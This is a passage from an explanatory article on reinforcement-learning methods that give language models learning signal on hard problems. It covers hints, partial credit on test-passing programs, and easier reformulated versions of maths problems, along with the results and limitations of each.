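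Other figures are weaker evidence than they look. After AdaPrefix-GRPO training, the model solved about 17% of the problems that it had failed 16 times in a row before training. Beliaev gives no comparable figure for GRPO, and 16 failures can't rule out a success rate of up to 17% before training. With SAGE, the share of problems that Llama-3.2-3B never solved during training fell from 40.2% to 30.0%, but problems solved only with hints appear to count as solved.

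Hints also require a reference solution or a correct one from another source, so they can't help with problems that nobody has solved. They don't supply the missing counterfactuals either, but they shorten the stretch of reasoning that shares the credit and create the successes that step-level hindsight methods need. However, Beliaev points out that success on the last part of a solution may teach the model little about the first part.

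### Partial credit

A developer can also reward something more common than full success. *RLVP* (2026) adds rewards for steps that a program can verify, such as running tests, so four failed attempts to fix a bug no longer all get the same score. In the running example, a reward for reaching M would let the agent rank A and B after about 100 episodes per action instead of 12,000. Rewarding an intermediate result also reduces the first obstacle, but only if that result leads to success.

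Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested partial credit on puzzles that require writing a program to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented the programming language, so no model could have seen it before. Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle in one family, and GRPO made no progress on that family when only programs that passed every test earned a reward.

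The researchers then rewarded the fraction of tests that a program passed. The reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. A program can pass many tests with a wrong rule, and improving that rule may not lead to the right one.

But partial credit was enough as a warm-up. When the researchers switched back to rewarding only full success, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. They call this jump "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long plateau. The delay is less surprising given that each step used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a success about every 13 steps. The warm-up only had to make successes frequent enough for ordinary training to learn from them.

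This failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit again rose a little and levelled off but the full success rate stayed at zero. Training on easier puzzles first was an alternative, though the choice of puzzles mattered. Practice on pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete mastery of the original family, which also involves finding patterns, but practice on equally difficult number-comparison puzzles did not. Sun and colleagues note that suitable related problems may not exist for every task. Programming also suits partial credit because tests provide it easily, whereas grading the steps of a mathematical argument takes a lot of work.

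### Easier versions of the same problem

*Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) rewrites mathematics problems in forms that keep the same answer. Each problem starts as a multiple-choice question with four options. Once the model answers correctly in half of its attempts, it moves on to ten options, then to a version that reveals some digits of the answer, and finally to the original question. Unlike hints, these versions can be written from the final answer alone, without a worked solution.

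Qwen3-4B had failed to solve any of the training problems in 64 attempts. On such hard problems in their original form, Cog-DRIFT raised accuracy from 0 to 10.1% for Qwen3-4B and 8.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 6.4% and 0% for ordinary GRPO. GRPO also lowered both models' average scores across six benchmarks, while Cog-DRIFT raised them by about 5 points.

Multiple choice creates successes partly by letting the model guess. Before training, the model chose correctly among four options 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. If it guessed whenever it couldn't work out the answer, about 65% of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and GRPO would have reinforced the reasoning behind those too. This may be why the question format affects how well training transfers to the original problems. In a separate test, the researchers trained models on correct answers to one type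 of question and then tested them on those problems. Accuracy was 11.1% after training with four options, 15.5% with ten and 18.9% with partly revealed answers, which are harder to guess.

Some problems that seem unsolvable are defective. Of the 8,922 that Qwen3-4B never solved, a stronger model, GPT-5.4, classified only 5,922 as complete and answerable. The researchers kept the 958 for which GPT-5.4's most common answer over three tries matched the reference answer. This filter also removes sound problems that GPT-5.4 gets wrong, so the 89% it removed were not necessarily all defective. When a problem lacks a necessary figure or has the wrong reference answer, more sampling is wasted, and a rare success would reward the model for a lucky guess or a wrong answer.
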